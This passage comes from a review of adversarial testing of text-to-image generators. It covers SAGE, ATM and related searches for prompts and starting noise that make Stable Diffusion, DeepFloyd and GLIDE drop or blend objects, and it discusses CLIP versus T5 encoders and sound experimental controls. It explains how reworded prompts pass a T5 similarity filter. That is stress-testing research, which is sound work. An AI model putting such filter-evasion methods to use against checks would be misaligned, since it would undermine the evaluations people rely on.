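In another pair that Wang and colleagues published, the original prompt is "digital concept art of a guardian robot in a rural setting by a barn", and the adversarial version is "digital theory design of a defender robot in a provincial context by a stable". "Theory" can replace "concept" in some sentences, but "concept art" is a fixed phrase for drawings that plan the look of a film or game, and "theory design" has no particular meaning. In a third pair, a lizard with "an epic idea" became a chameleon with "an heroic guess".

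Part of the problem is that ChatGPT suggested substitutes for each word separately. The robot prompt has seven changed words. If each change had a 90% chance of preserving the meaning, the whole prompt would keep its meaning less than half the time.

The T5 filter should catch such prompts, but a similarity above 0.9 is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a prompt's vector is the average of its word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and each substitute has a cosine of 0.8 with the word it replaces. The full robot prompt has 16 words, of which nine stay the same, so its similarity to the original is

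$$\frac{9+7\times0.8}{16}\approx0.91$$

In the Berlin prompt, three of the five words stay the same, which gives $(3+2\times0.8)/5=0.92$. Both prompts pass.

T5's actual vectors are more complicated than this, and Wang and colleagues don't report the similarity of these pairs. But the example shows two likely reasons why the filter lets them through. The unchanged words keep the average high, and related words can have similar vectors even if they don't mean the same thing. "Berlin" and "metropolis", for example, both appear in sentences about cities.

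The search then makes the filter's mistakes more common among the results. A change of meaning is more likely to ruin the picture than a faithful synonym is, so the search tends to keep prompts that the filter should have rejected. A higher threshold would catch more of these prompts but also reject more genuine paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is "not completely accurate". Their human judges counted changes of meaning as failures, so the 44% success rate excludes them. The CLIP losses still include them, so some of the reported rise in loss may come from pictures that correctly show what the new prompt asks for.

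Added strings can change the meaning of a prompt too. Shahgir and colleagues give the example of adding "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo" to "A backpack in a forest" to get a cabin. The string contains the word "cottages", so a generator that draws a cabin is arguably following its prompt. Their method can ban chosen tokens, including synonyms of the target.

A simple way to test whether a new prompt has changed the meaning is to show people the picture with only that prompt. If the picture matches it, the generator did not fail. SAGE's human evaluation is similar. Raters compare each picture with the prompt that produced it, and also check whether the prompt is natural and intelligible.

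### When the starting noise is to blame

An image generator can also fail on a simple prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed at "A photo of a cat" and let SAGE change only the starting noise. SAGE found two kinds of failure. Some pictures were so distorted that they showed nothing recognisable. Others looked natural but showed only a background that went with the object, not the object. To find the second kind, the search used an extra classifier that separated natural pictures from distorted ones.

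These failures matter only if the generator might start from such noise. SAGE can change each number in the noise by up to 1, which is large given their standard deviation of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore checked the altered noise with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a normal distribution. They counted the noise as an outlier if the test gave a p-value below 0.05, and also set limits on its mean and variance.

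SAGE's outlier rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 12.7%, which isn't much higher than the roughly 5% of ordinary noise that the Shapiro-Wilk test would reject by chance. Excluding the outliers, about 70% of SAGE's searches produced a confirmed failure, compared with 3.1% for the standard attack.

However, the Shapiro-Wilk test ignores the order of the numbers. Moving all the large values to the left side of the array would not change the result, although the generator would almost never draw such noise. A search could therefore arrange ordinary values in an unusual pattern and still pass the test.

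Liu and colleagues also found connected regions around the noise that produced distorted pictures. Any noise from such a region gave a similar distortion, even with different prompts. They argue that random sampling must sometimes land there, because the region has a probability above zero. That's true, but the probability can still be tiny. For example, if each of 1,000 numbers in the noise independently had a 90% chance of falling within the region's limits, all of them would do so less than once in $10^{45}$ draws.

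Random sampling is much better evidence. Liu and colleagues report that it can also produce distorted pictures, but they don't say how often. They do give rates for pictures that lack the requested object. They ran SAGE on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ranked the categories by how quickly the search succeeded. They then picked five common categories from the most fragile ones (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp) and generated 25,000 random pictures of them.

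| Generator | Noise searches that succeed | Relative size of failure region | Random pictures that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.0% | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.5% | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 96.5% | 0.060 | 50.5% |

The generators rank in the same order on all three measures, so the searches probably tell us something about how they fail in ordinary use, though three generators are too few to establish a precise relation. The rates apply only to brittle objects, and a typical object should fail less often.

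These rates matter for SAGE's prompt results because SAGE counts a prompt as a success if more than 10 of 100 new pictures fail. A prompt with a true failure rate of 2.7% would pass that threshold by luck less than once in 10,000 tests. At 9.2%, it would pass about 31% of the time, and at 50.5% it would almost always pass, even if the added words did nothing.

Liu and colleagues write that the five brittle objects differ from the 20 in their main experiment, but "car" is on both lists. The problem is probably small for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the successful prompts failed 67.5% of the time on average. It's more serious for GLIDE, where they failed 76.4% of the time.

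### Which controls does a sound diagnosis need?

The first check is to run the prompt again with **fresh seeds**, which the search didn't use, because the wording may fail only with the noise from the search. The check needs enough seeds, since a prompt that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of producing ten good pictures in a row. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving image generators, uses one picture per prompt to monitor training but averages four for its final evaluation. Four pictures per prompt can be enough for an average over many prompts, but they're too few to estimate the failure rate of any one prompt.

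The **baseline failure rate** shows how often the generator fails without the adversarial change. Testers should run the original prompt on the same fresh seeds as the adversarial one, along with a few random rewordings to check whether any change of similar size would cause as many failures. For example, in Liu and colleagues' tests, 66% of the pictures of a cat "chasing" dogs failed, but so did 29% of those of a cat "playing with" dogs, so the choice of verb can account for only the 37-point difference.

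An **independent scorer** should have different weaknesses from the one that guided the search, and it shouldn't help choose the winning prompt. Otherwise the search can exploit its mistakes too. It is also useful to check whether the results change with a different scorer. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the scorer, the top three image models stayed the same, but three others changed places.

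But that check used the same checklists, so a badly worded question could have misled both judges. Ban and colleagues kept the judge and had GPT-5.4 write new questions. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. A prompt and its baseline therefore need the same questions, or a difference between the questions could look like a failure of the generator.

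Finally, **people need to check what the prompt means**, ideally before they see any pictures, so that a bad picture doesn't influence how they read it. They should also check some of the pictures the scorer accepted, because any failures it missed will be among them.

The three main studies each cover part of this:

| Study | Seeds | Baseline | Who judges the pictures | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
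| Liu and colleagues | 100 new pictures per prompt | For five brittle objects and some reworded prompts | Classifiers, then people | People check that the prompt is intelligible |
| Wang and colleagues | Two per prompt | Original prompt with the same seeds | CLIP-based scores, then people for a subset | T5 filter, then people |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Five pictures per attack | Prompts chosen so that the generator can draw both objects | InstructBLIP, compared with people on 200 pictures | Optional ban on synonyms of the target |

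Liu and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a given prompt fails repeatedly. Wang and colleagues took more care to keep the original meaning, but they used two seeds, which is too few to tell whether a prompt usually fails or failed by chance.

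## Which ordinary phrases fail, and is the text encoder to blame?

Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on 20 common objects, including cats, cars, laptops and butterflies, to look for readable prompts that fail. They repeated the search 512 times for each generator and had people judge the pictures.

| Generator | Successful searches | Average failure rate of the successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.8% | 67.5% |
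| DeepFloyd | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | 70.7% | 76.4% |

A search for a readable prompt succeeded if more than 10% of 100 new pictures failed, compared with 80% for searches over token embeddings. Liu and colleagues used the lower threshold because their classifiers couldn't check things like actions and viewpoints, and they had noticed that when several pictures lacked the object, many of the others didn't match the prompt either. So 59.8% is the share of searches that found a prompt above the 10% threshold, not the share of ordinary prompts that fail.

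Every search began with "A photo of a" because generators often do best with that wording. When Liu and colleagues let SAGE write prompts without it, the success rate rose to 75.2% and the average failure rate to 77.1%. Removing "A photo of" from prompts SAGE had already found also made them fail more often. For a prompt about a cat performing a traditional dance, the failure rate rose from 52% to 65%.

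### Ten kinds of failure

The prompts are easy to understand and have at most 15 words. Liu and colleagues sorted them by hand into ten kinds. The table gives each kind's average failure rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1, as judged by people.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | "A cat fighting fish" gives a fish and no cat | 66.3% |
| Noun and verb | "A cat drawing a flower" gives a drawing of a cat and a flower | 90.4% |
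| Noun and adjective | An adjective ends up on the wrong object, as if a black cat and a white dog swapped colours | 91.5% |
| Subject and object | A cat and a bottle of wine merge into a bottle with a cat's head | 78.9% |
| Words with salient features | "Khasi people" or "Korean" affects the whole picture too strongly | 73.3% |
| Composition | "Several people and a panda" gives only pandas | 80.7% |
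| Numbers | The picture shows the wrong number of things | 95.5% |
| Parts | "Cat feet" gives fluffy human feet | 87.3% |
| Viewpoints | "Looking from below" gives a face seen from the front | 89.5% |
| Fractions | A request for half of an object doesn't produce half of it | 71.8% |

These rates are for prompts that Liu and colleagues already knew to be difficult, so the 95.5% for numbers doesn't mean Stable Diffusion 2.1 miscounts in 95.5% of all pictures with a number in the prompt.

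These kinds of failure also overlap. "Several people and a panda" combines different objects and asks for more than one person, and Liu and colleagues mention it in their discussion of numbers. They found that numbers became harder when a prompt combined them with another difficulty. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a later evaluation method, divides failures more finely, into 27 kinds, including wrong counts.

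Some failures involve only one object. Generated animals usually face forwards. Asking for a view from below sometimes produced even more front views, often just a highly symmetrical face. Asking for a part of an animal sometimes produced an unidentifiable fluffy piece floating on its own.

### Fighting fish and chasing dogs

The cat disappears when it fights a fish because "fighting fish" is also the name of a popular aquarium fish. Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 consistently drew that fish, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd didn't make this mistake. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder, so the failure can't be due to something that all CLIP encoders share.

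"A cat drawing a flower" has a similar ambiguity, because "cat drawing" can mean a drawing of a cat. So does "a bird running back", which Liu and colleagues list as an unusual scene, because a running back is a player in American football. SAGE's opening may encourage such prompts, because "A photo of a cat" is easy to continue with a word ending in "-ing", and many of these words can also form part of a name. Testing "a cat that is fighting a fish" would show how much of the failure comes from the ambiguous grammar.

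Replacing "chasing" with "playing with" in the prompt about a cat chasing dogs lowered the failure rate from 66% to 29%. With 100 pictures per prompt, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ambiguity doesn't explain the failures, because "chasing dogs" isn't the name of a breed. The failed pictures often showed an unidentifiable object chasing a dog.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations that could apply to this prompt. A chasing cat stretches and bends in ways that are hard to draw, and some combinations of subject and action are rare in real life, so the generator has few examples to learn from. Swapping the animals would help separate the two explanations, because "a dog chasing a cat" is a familiar scene that still needs a running cat. If the cat still came out badly, its pose would be the more likely problem.

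SAGE's examples are probably a small sample of what can go wrong. *FailureAtlas* (2025) later searched for the smallest concepts that make a generator fail and found hundreds of thousands of previously unknown groups of errors in Stable Diffusion models.

### Comparing CLIP with T5

To investigate the causes, Liu and colleagues had LLaMA suggest synonyms for the damaging word, swapped the subject and object around a verb, and reworded prompts while keeping the main idea. They also compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, whose text encoder is T5-XXL, a large version of T5.

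| Kind | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (CLIP) | DeepFloyd (T5) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 90.4% | 26.5% | 63.9 |
| Noun and adjective | 91.5% | 31.4% | 60.1 |
| Subject and object | 78.9% | 42.6% | 36.3 |
| Words with salient features | 73.3% | 38.6% | 34.7 |
| Actions | 66.3% | 50.1% | 16.2 |

DeepFloyd was also better at composition. It did somewhat better with numbers and fractions but still made mistakes with both. Both generators had trouble with parts and viewpoints.

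From this, Liu and colleagues infer that failures have two main sources. Where DeepFloyd does much better, they mostly blame the CLIP encoder. In training, CLIP can often match a caption with its picture from the objects alone, without learning how they relate. Many of its training pictures also have captions about a single object, which might explain why the generator merges a cat with a bottle.

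When both generators struggle with a phrase, the researchers attribute more of the failure to the denoising network. For example, when a prompt asked for half of a cat's face, DeepFloyd often drew a half-covered face, and it also drew faces that looked like stickers or floated without a body. The fraction evidently affected the picture, but the network couldn't turn it into a realistic cat.

For actions, Stable Diffusion tended to draw an attractive picture with an object missing, which Liu and colleagues see as a sign of trouble in the encoder. DeepFloyd more often drew all the objects but distorted them. The researchers report that this happened in 33.2% of its images. Distortion accounts for about two thirds of DeepFloyd's 50.1% failure rate if that figure covers all its images from these prompts, or one third if it covers only the failed ones.

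A picture alone is weak evidence of whether the text encoder or the generator failed. Liu and colleagues argue that when a prompt for "cat feet" produces fluffy human feet, the generator received the request but couldn't draw it. But we would also expect this kind of picture, with the right elements wrongly combined, if the encoder had passed on "cat" and "feet" without the relation between them.

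### Prompts chosen on one generator and tested on another

DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion differ in more than their text encoders. DeepFloyd generates a small image directly in pixels and then enlarges it in stages, whereas Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the image. Their denoising networks and training also differ. Any of these differences could help DeepFloyd apply an adjective to the right object.

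The choice of prompts is probably a bigger problem. Suppose two generators each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a researcher collects prompts that the first one gets wrong and tries them on the second, the first will have a failure rate of 100% and the second 10%. The second will look far better only because the researcher didn't search for its failures too.

Something like this seems to have happened here. The ten main examples and the longer lists in the appendix are all prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 got wrong. The failure rates suggest the same. The average over all of SAGE's successful prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 67.5%, but nine of the ten kinds average 71.8% or more. Those figures are consistent only if at least 78% of the successful prompts were about actions, the remaining kind. More likely, Liu and colleagues chose prompts that failed especially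 badly. DeepFloyd's five failure rates in the comparison are all well below the 60.4% average for prompts that SAGE found on DeepFloyd itself.

When SAGE searched each generator separately, the difference was much smaller than the 64 points for noun-verb relations. It succeeded in 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 52.1% on DeepFloyd. With 512 searches on each, that 7.7-point difference probably isn't due to chance. T5 may prevent some of the failures that are common with CLIP, but searching DeepFloyd directly still finds many others.

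The pattern across the kinds of prompt is more informative than the size of any one difference. Action prompts still failed half the time on DeepFloyd, even though they had probably come from a search on Stable Diffusion, so they seem to be difficult for both models. Noun-verb prompts failed nearly always on Stable Diffusion but only about a quarter of the time on DeepFloyd, so something about Stable Diffusion makes these phrases especially hard. A fairer test would also take prompts found on DeepFloyd and run them on Stable Diffusion, though it still wouldn't show whether the text encoder was responsible.

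### Does CLIP lose track of who does what?

Other studies test CLIP without generating pictures. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes the Winoground test. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the task is to match each caption with its picture. Models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance. The paper also cites work that found problems with spatial relations, negation and counting.

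Training on text alone doesn't guarantee that a model will use word order, either. According to the same paper, shuffling the words harms BERT, a language model, much less than people expected.

Winoground tests the text and image encoders together, so a poor result could come from either. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) tests the text encoder alone. It trains a second model to rebuild a prompt from the single vector that CLIP uses to summarise it, then counts how often the result matches the original exactly. If two prompts have nearly the same vector, the second model can't distinguish them.

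A larger CLIP encoder scored 20.7 points higher than a small one on prompts without spatial relations, but only 4 points higher on prompts with them. First training the text encoder on ordinary text helped more broadly, adding 15.7 points on prompts without negation or multiple objects and 29 points on prompts with negation.

The study also tested a version of CLIP trained with deliberately misleading captions. Its score rose by 16.3 points on prompts where word order matters, such as "a cat chasing a dog", and by 12.8 points on prompts where it doesn't, such as "a cat and a dog". So most of the improvement wasn't specific to word order.

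*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares a small CLIP encoder with a "bag of words", a count of the words in a caption. The experiment changed one colour or relation word in a caption and tested whether a probe could identify the new word from CLIP's vector. A probe is a simple model used to read one kind of information from another model's internal numbers. CLIP kept 94% of the bag of words' signal for colours, but only 19% for spatial relations.

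The probe had trouble recovering the word itself, regardless of which object it applied to. In the main test, it identified the new relation about 13% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. When the text contained only the sentence with the change, it was right about 55% of the time. Surrounding text therefore caused much of the difficulty, and SAGE's short prompts may be less affected.

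The experiment also swapped the two objects in a caption, as in "a cat on a box" and "a box on a cat". A probe told the two versions apart 57.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a bag of words. Part of this small advantage might come from one version describing a more plausible scene.

But CLIP's text vectors do keep some relations. CLIP often fails to match a picture to the right caption when the choices are "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "an orange triangle and a blue square". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms this failure but argues that the text vectors on their own preserve which colour goes with which shape, and that the difficulty lies in comparing them with the picture's vector. The usual tests don't distinguish between information missing from the vectors and a failure to compare them.

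This makes Winoground weaker evidence about image generators, because a denoising network can learn its own way of using the text vectors instead of relying on CLIP's similarity score. The vectors might contain usable information about colours even though CLIP can't match it to a picture. The probing results suggest that they contain less information about spatial relations.

### The cat's vector stays the same

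The probes that read CLIP's text embeddings usually use one summary vector, but Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token. *TIE* (2026) explains that in the CLIP encoders of the Stable Diffusion family, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

The encoder computes each word's vector without using anything that comes later, so "fighting" can't change the vector for "cat" in "a photo of a cat fighting fish". The first five words get exactly the same vectors as in "a photo of a cat and fish". The encodings can differ only in the vectors for the words after "cat" and for the end and padding tokens that follow the prompt.

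So the denoising network still receives the same "cat" vector when it draws a picture without a cat. The encoder may have caused the failure by giving "fish" and the later tokens misleading vectors, and the network may have relied on those vectors too heavily. It's hard to blame either part alone when the failure depends on how they work together. In T5, by contrast, each word's vector can depend on the whole sentence, including the words after it.

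Signals inside CLIP may still help predict a failure. *TIE* uses token entropy to estimate the risk that an object will be missing from the image. A second measure, from the encoder's first attention layer, indicates how strongly an adjective is attached to its object. The method computes both before the generator produces an image.

### Changing only the encoder

A better test of the encoder would keep the rest of the generator the same. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) comes closer by comparing CLIP, T5-XXL and several large language models as the text encoder of an image generator. T5-XXL beat CLIP on all eleven scores, by 0.08 to 0.25. The first score, for example, was 0.741 with T5-XXL and 0.622 with CLIP.

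That's stronger support for Liu and colleagues' view than their own comparison with DeepFloyd. But it doesn't show which feature of T5 helps, because T5 differs from the CLIP encoder in both size and training data. T5-XXL has about 4.7 billion parameters, 13 times as many as the CLIP encoder's 354 million.

The size of the text encoder probably matters. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts an earlier comparison by the developers of the image generator Imagen, who found that larger text encoders gave better pictures and that T5-XXL greatly improved the match with the text. But how the generator reads the encoder's output also makes a difference. In the study of language models, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than T5 when the generator used only their last layer.

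Another approach is to retrain the encoder and put it back into an existing generator. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) did this for negation, which isn't one of SAGE's ten kinds. A CLIP encoder trained on examples with negation gave Stable Diffusion the best accuracy of the versions tested. Since the change was in the encoder, this is fairly direct evidence that the original encoder had been limiting the generator's accuracy.

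Even then, the accuracy was only 45.65%, so most of the problem remained. Stable Diffusion did worse with CoN-CLIP, another encoder that researchers had retrained for negation, than with its original encoder. A denoising network learns to use the vectors of one particular encoder, so vectors that represent the text better may still be less useful if the network wasn't trained on them.

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a design that could separate these effects more cleanly. It trains image generators with T5, CLIP or a table that assigns a fixed random vector to each token. The random vectors contain no information about how words relate. One version also leaves out word order, while another adds each word's position. If a generator can draw the right relation from random vectors with positions, its own network must have learned to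 work out the relation from word order.

Newer generators give another reason not to blame CLIP alone, since adding another text encoder, T5, evidently doesn't ensure that a generator can put objects in the right places. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that the Stable Diffusion 3 series combines two CLIP encoders with T5, and that FLUX.1 relies on T5 for its main text input. In *AMVICC* (2026), a benchmark of visual mistakes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still scored only 12.5% on pairs of prompts about position and relations. All three generators tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, had trouble with counting.

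## Why can one added word make an object vanish?

ATM, the method Du and colleagues used to attack Stable Diffusion, can replace or add words in a prompt but never changes the noun for the object it tries to remove. If an attack on "A photo of a bat" makes the bat disappear from the image, the new prompt still contains the word "bat".

ATM adjusts word weights with the Gumbel-softmax, as DPO-Diff does, but it can choose from the whole vocabulary instead of a few synonyms. At each step it makes a picture, and a CLIP classifier scores that picture for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet. The program then changes the weights to lower a margin loss:

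$$\ell=\max\Bigl(0,\;h_y-\max_{i\neq y}h_i+\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the score for the requested category, the next term is the highest score of any other category, and $\kappa$ is 30. If "bat" scores 28 and the runner-up scores 25, the loss is 33. If "bat" falls to 22 while another category rises to 29, the loss is 23. The loss reaches zero only when another category leads "bat" by 30. CLIP classifiers usually multiply the cosine similarity by 100, and an ordinary picture has a similarity of about 0.28 to its own prompt, so a lead of 30 is practically impossible. On that scale, the search keeps trying to lower the loss until it runs out of steps.

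Two penalties are supposed to keep the new prompt close to the old one. The fluency penalty compares the learned word weights with a language model's predictions, so after "a photo of a bat and a" it would favour "ball" over "although". The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, which matches each word of the original prompt with the most similar word in the new one and gives rare words more weight.

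Under the paper's formula, the similarity penalty doesn't discourage adding words to the end of a prompt. If ATM adds "and a ball", each original word still matches itself perfectly, because the language model that supplies the word vectors processes text from left to right, so later words don't change earlier vectors. The similarity score stays at its maximum however much the added words change the picture.

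### What ATM counts as a success

Du and colleagues tested all 1,000 categories. The short prompts were "A photo of a" followed by the category's name, and the long ones were descriptions written by ChatGPT and checked by people. For each prompt, ATM ran 100 search steps, then drew up to 100 new prompts from the learned weights and made one picture from each. A new prompt succeeded if the classifier's top category wasn't the requested one.

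The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by 1,000, but Du and colleagues don't explain how they turn the results of up to 100 prompts per category into one success or failure. One mislabelled picture can't have been enough to count as a success. If CLIP mislabelled just 2% of ordinary pictures, 87% of the categories would have at least one mislabelled picture in 100 tries without any attack, yet random changes to long prompts succeeded only 41.4% of the time.

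A more serious problem is that the classifier picks only one category. One of Du and colleagues' examples is "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe". A picture that clearly showed both animals would count as a successful attack if the giraffe got the higher score. The success rates therefore include an unknown number of pictures that match their prompts, and there is no rate for unchanged prompts to compare them with.

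In the table, text similarity is the CLIP similarity between the old and new prompts.

| Prompts | Search | Success | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random changes | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random changes | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | ATM, 50 steps | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| Long | ATM, 100 steps | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| Long | ATM, 150 steps | 67.2% | 0.82 |
| Long | ATM, no penalties | 91.3% | 0.37 |
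| Long | ATM, similarity penalty only | 89.8% | 0.51 |
| Long | ATM, fluency penalty only | 81.7% | 0.79 |

The 50-step version gives the best evidence that the search works, although the paper treats it as a weaker setting. It succeeded far more often than random changes to long prompts, and its prompts stayed slightly closer to the originals. At 100 steps, part of the extra success may come from changing what the prompt asks for. Du and colleagues attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting.

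The fluency penalty was the main reason the prompts stayed similar, but prompts with a text similarity of 0.84 can still differ greatly in meaning. One long prompt began by describing clogs as a type of footwear with a thick, rigid sole. ATM's version began "A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak", and the word "Clogs" appeared only in the next sentence. Few people would know what to draw from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues also note that ATM's prompts often contain several objects and are sometimes ungrammatical.

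Du and colleagues sorted ATM's finds into four patterns, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Does the faster object win?

In the first pattern, the object named by a new noun replaces the original one. Changing "peak" to "peafowl" in a long prompt about a mountain produced a peafowl and no mountain. To rule out the influence of the other words, Du and colleagues encoded a short prompt with "mountain" and another with "peafowl" separately, then gave both sets of vectors to the denoising network. The image again showed almost nothing of the mountain. Since the text encoder never processed the two words together, the mountain must have been lost during denoising in this example.

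Their explanation is that some objects take shape faster than others. They measured this with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two pictures and gives identical pictures a score of 1. If $x_t$ is the picture at step $t$ and $x_0$ is the finished one, the speed is

$$v(t)\approx s(t)-s(t+1),\qquad s(t)=\mathrm{SSIM}(x_t,x_0)$$

The steps count down, so if the similarity rises from 0.30 at step 41 to 0.34 at step 40, the speed at step 40 is 0.04.

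Du and colleagues then made 1,000 pictures of various categories from the same starting noise and plotted how closely each resembled its final form at each step. A few pictures resembled their final form early on, when most were still far from it, and a few still lagged behind near the end, when most were almost finished. A second measure, LPIPS, which compares pictures by a neural network's features, gave similar results. They conclude that when a prompt names two objects, the one that forms faster takes over the outline and the other doesn't appear.

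It makes sense that an early lead would matter, because an object missing from the image after the first few steps has little chance of appearing later. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 forms an image's overall shape in those steps and fills in details later. The prompt also has most of its effect early on. Leaving it out of the later steps barely changed the pictures and cut computation by at least a quarter.

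*Predicated Diffusion* (2023) gives an example of such a takeover. For a prompt about a white teddy bear and a smiling girl, the heat map for "bear" filled the whole picture at the first step, and the finished picture had no girl.

But the 1,000-picture comparison only shows that pictures develop at different speeds. It doesn't test objects against each other, so it can't show that the faster one makes the slower one vanish. SSIM also covers the background, so a picture with a plain sky might count as fast whatever object is in front of it. A direct test would measure how fast each object develops on its own, over many seeds, and then try to predict which one vanishes when a prompt names both.

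A rival explanation with better evidence is that an object can go missing when its heat map overlaps with the other object's. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2024) ran 190 prompts of the form "a ... and a ..." through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the strength, spread and overlap of the two objects' heat maps. Of the three, overlap correlated most strongly with missing objects. Using gradients to push the centres of the two maps apart during the first 25 of 50 denoising steps raised people's ratings of whether the objects were present by 23.3 percentage points.

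An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but separating the maps could help even if overlap didn't cause the problem. Speed and overlap may also act together, since an object that forms quickly could spread across the picture before the other has any space. A noun's typical speed can't determine the outcome alone, because the starting noise also matters. Marioriyad and colleagues trace one missing bird to an unlucky seed.

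It is debatable whether the mountain prompt is still the same request after the change. The new prompt includes a peafowl, so drawing one is correct. It still mentions a mountain, so leaving the mountain out is a failure, but a less serious one than the success rate suggests.

### A feather in the shape of a salmon

In the second pattern, the model blends two objects. Given "a silver salmon and a feather", Stable Diffusion drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. Du and colleagues suspected that the model mixed up the two objects because their rough shapes are alike.

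They tested this by changing the prompt partway through denoising. They started with "a photo of a silver salmon" and ran the program to step 42, early in a countdown from 49. Then they switched to "a photo of a feather" and let it finish. The program turned the beginnings of the salmon into a feather, and the result closely resembled the picture from the prompt that named both. When they switched to "magician" instead, nothing like a magician appeared.

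This comes closer to showing a cause than the speed plots do, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the expected result. It shows that the rough shape of one object can become another object if the shapes are compatible. Du and colleagues give more such pairs in an appendix, but they don't measure how similar the outlines are or count how often similar pairs blend. They also extend the idea to "a howler monkey and a snake" by comparing the snake with a trunk that appears alongside the monkey, but almost any two objects have something in common if the choice of what to compare is that free.

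Similar text vectors might also cause blends. In *Schrödinger's Bat*, White and Cotterell (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the average of two prompts' encodings. The average of "cat" and "tree" produced both a cat and a tree in 22 of 30 pictures, but the average of "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal. They suggest that similar concepts share space in the encoding. Cats and dogs are alike in both shape and meaning, so either similarity could explain the hybrid. A salmon and a feather are a better test of the shape explanation because they have little in common except their outline.

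Here the new prompt still clearly includes the salmon. Anyone drawing "a silver salmon and a feather" would draw two things, so the blend is a real failure.

### How does "ball" change the bat?

The third pattern depends on words with more than one meaning. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" replaced the animal with a baseball bat. Du and colleagues made 100 pictures from each of three prompts, containing "a bat", "a baseball bat" and "a bat and a ball", and plotted their CLIP vectors in two dimensions. The pictures for "a bat and a ball" spread across the areas of the other two groups, so adding "ball" makes the sports meaning more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

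"Ball" comes after "bat", so it can't change CLIP's vector for "bat", just as "fighting" couldn't change the one for "cat". The difference has to come from the vectors after "bat". *STEDiff* (2026) says that Stable Diffusion fills unused places in the 77-token prompt with copies of an end token, and reports that even one of these is enough to produce a similar picture. According to *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), language models usually mask such padding so that it carries no meaning, but CLIP doesn't. "A photo of a bat and a ball" uses eight places for words and one for the start token, which leaves 68 vectors that can all reflect "ball".

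These end tokens strongly influence the picture. Yi and colleagues swapped them between 1,000 pairs of prompts, for example combining the words "A blue bird" with the end tokens of "A brown chair". The pictures tended to follow the end tokens, especially in their shapes. An added word can therefore outweigh the original noun without changing that noun's vector.

White and Cotterell made 30 pictures from the prompt "a bat", and all of them showed the animal. With "a bat and a baseball fly through the air", 22 of 30 pictures showed only the animal, four showed only a sports bat, two showed both and two showed neither. The vector for "bat" is identical in the two prompts, so any effect of the wording must come from the vectors after it.

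They also tried changing only the vector for "bat". Using pairs of phrases such as "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", they estimated a direction for each meaning, then removed one from the vector and added the other. Editing the vector in the baseball prompt towards the sports meaning raised the number of pictures with only a sports bat from 4 to 24. Editing it towards the animal meaning gave 27 pictures with only the animal.

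So the word's own vector matters too, and changing it can switch the meaning. White and Cotterell go further and argue that CLIP's vector for "bat" contains a sum of both meanings. Their edit doesn't quite show this, because it adds the wanted meaning and might work even if the vector didn't already contain it.

Adding "a traitor" to the prompt turned a warthog into a military vehicle or aircraft. This is a better example of failure than "a bat and a ball", because a sports bat is still a reasonable response to that prompt. "Warthog" is also a nickname for an American attack plane, which may explain the picture, but the mention of a traitor gives a reader little reason to think of the plane.

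### Does the first noun have an advantage?

Du and colleagues based their fourth pattern on word position. In the long prompt about clogs, using "pistol" in place of "footwear", which comes before "Clogs", produced a pistol, but using it in place of "Dutch", which comes after "Clogs", still produced clogs.

These words differ in more than position. "Footwear" names the kind of object, so replacing it changes the request to a type of pistol, while "Dutch" only describes a culture associated with clogs. To remove this difference, Du and colleagues used "A photo of A, B and C" with "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in different orders. These prompts all list the same three objects, but one set of three nouns is too little to establish a rule. Du and colleagues also report that the earlier replacement matters more for some nouns and the later one for others. That pattern would fit almost any result,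 and it can't be used to predict which position will matter more.

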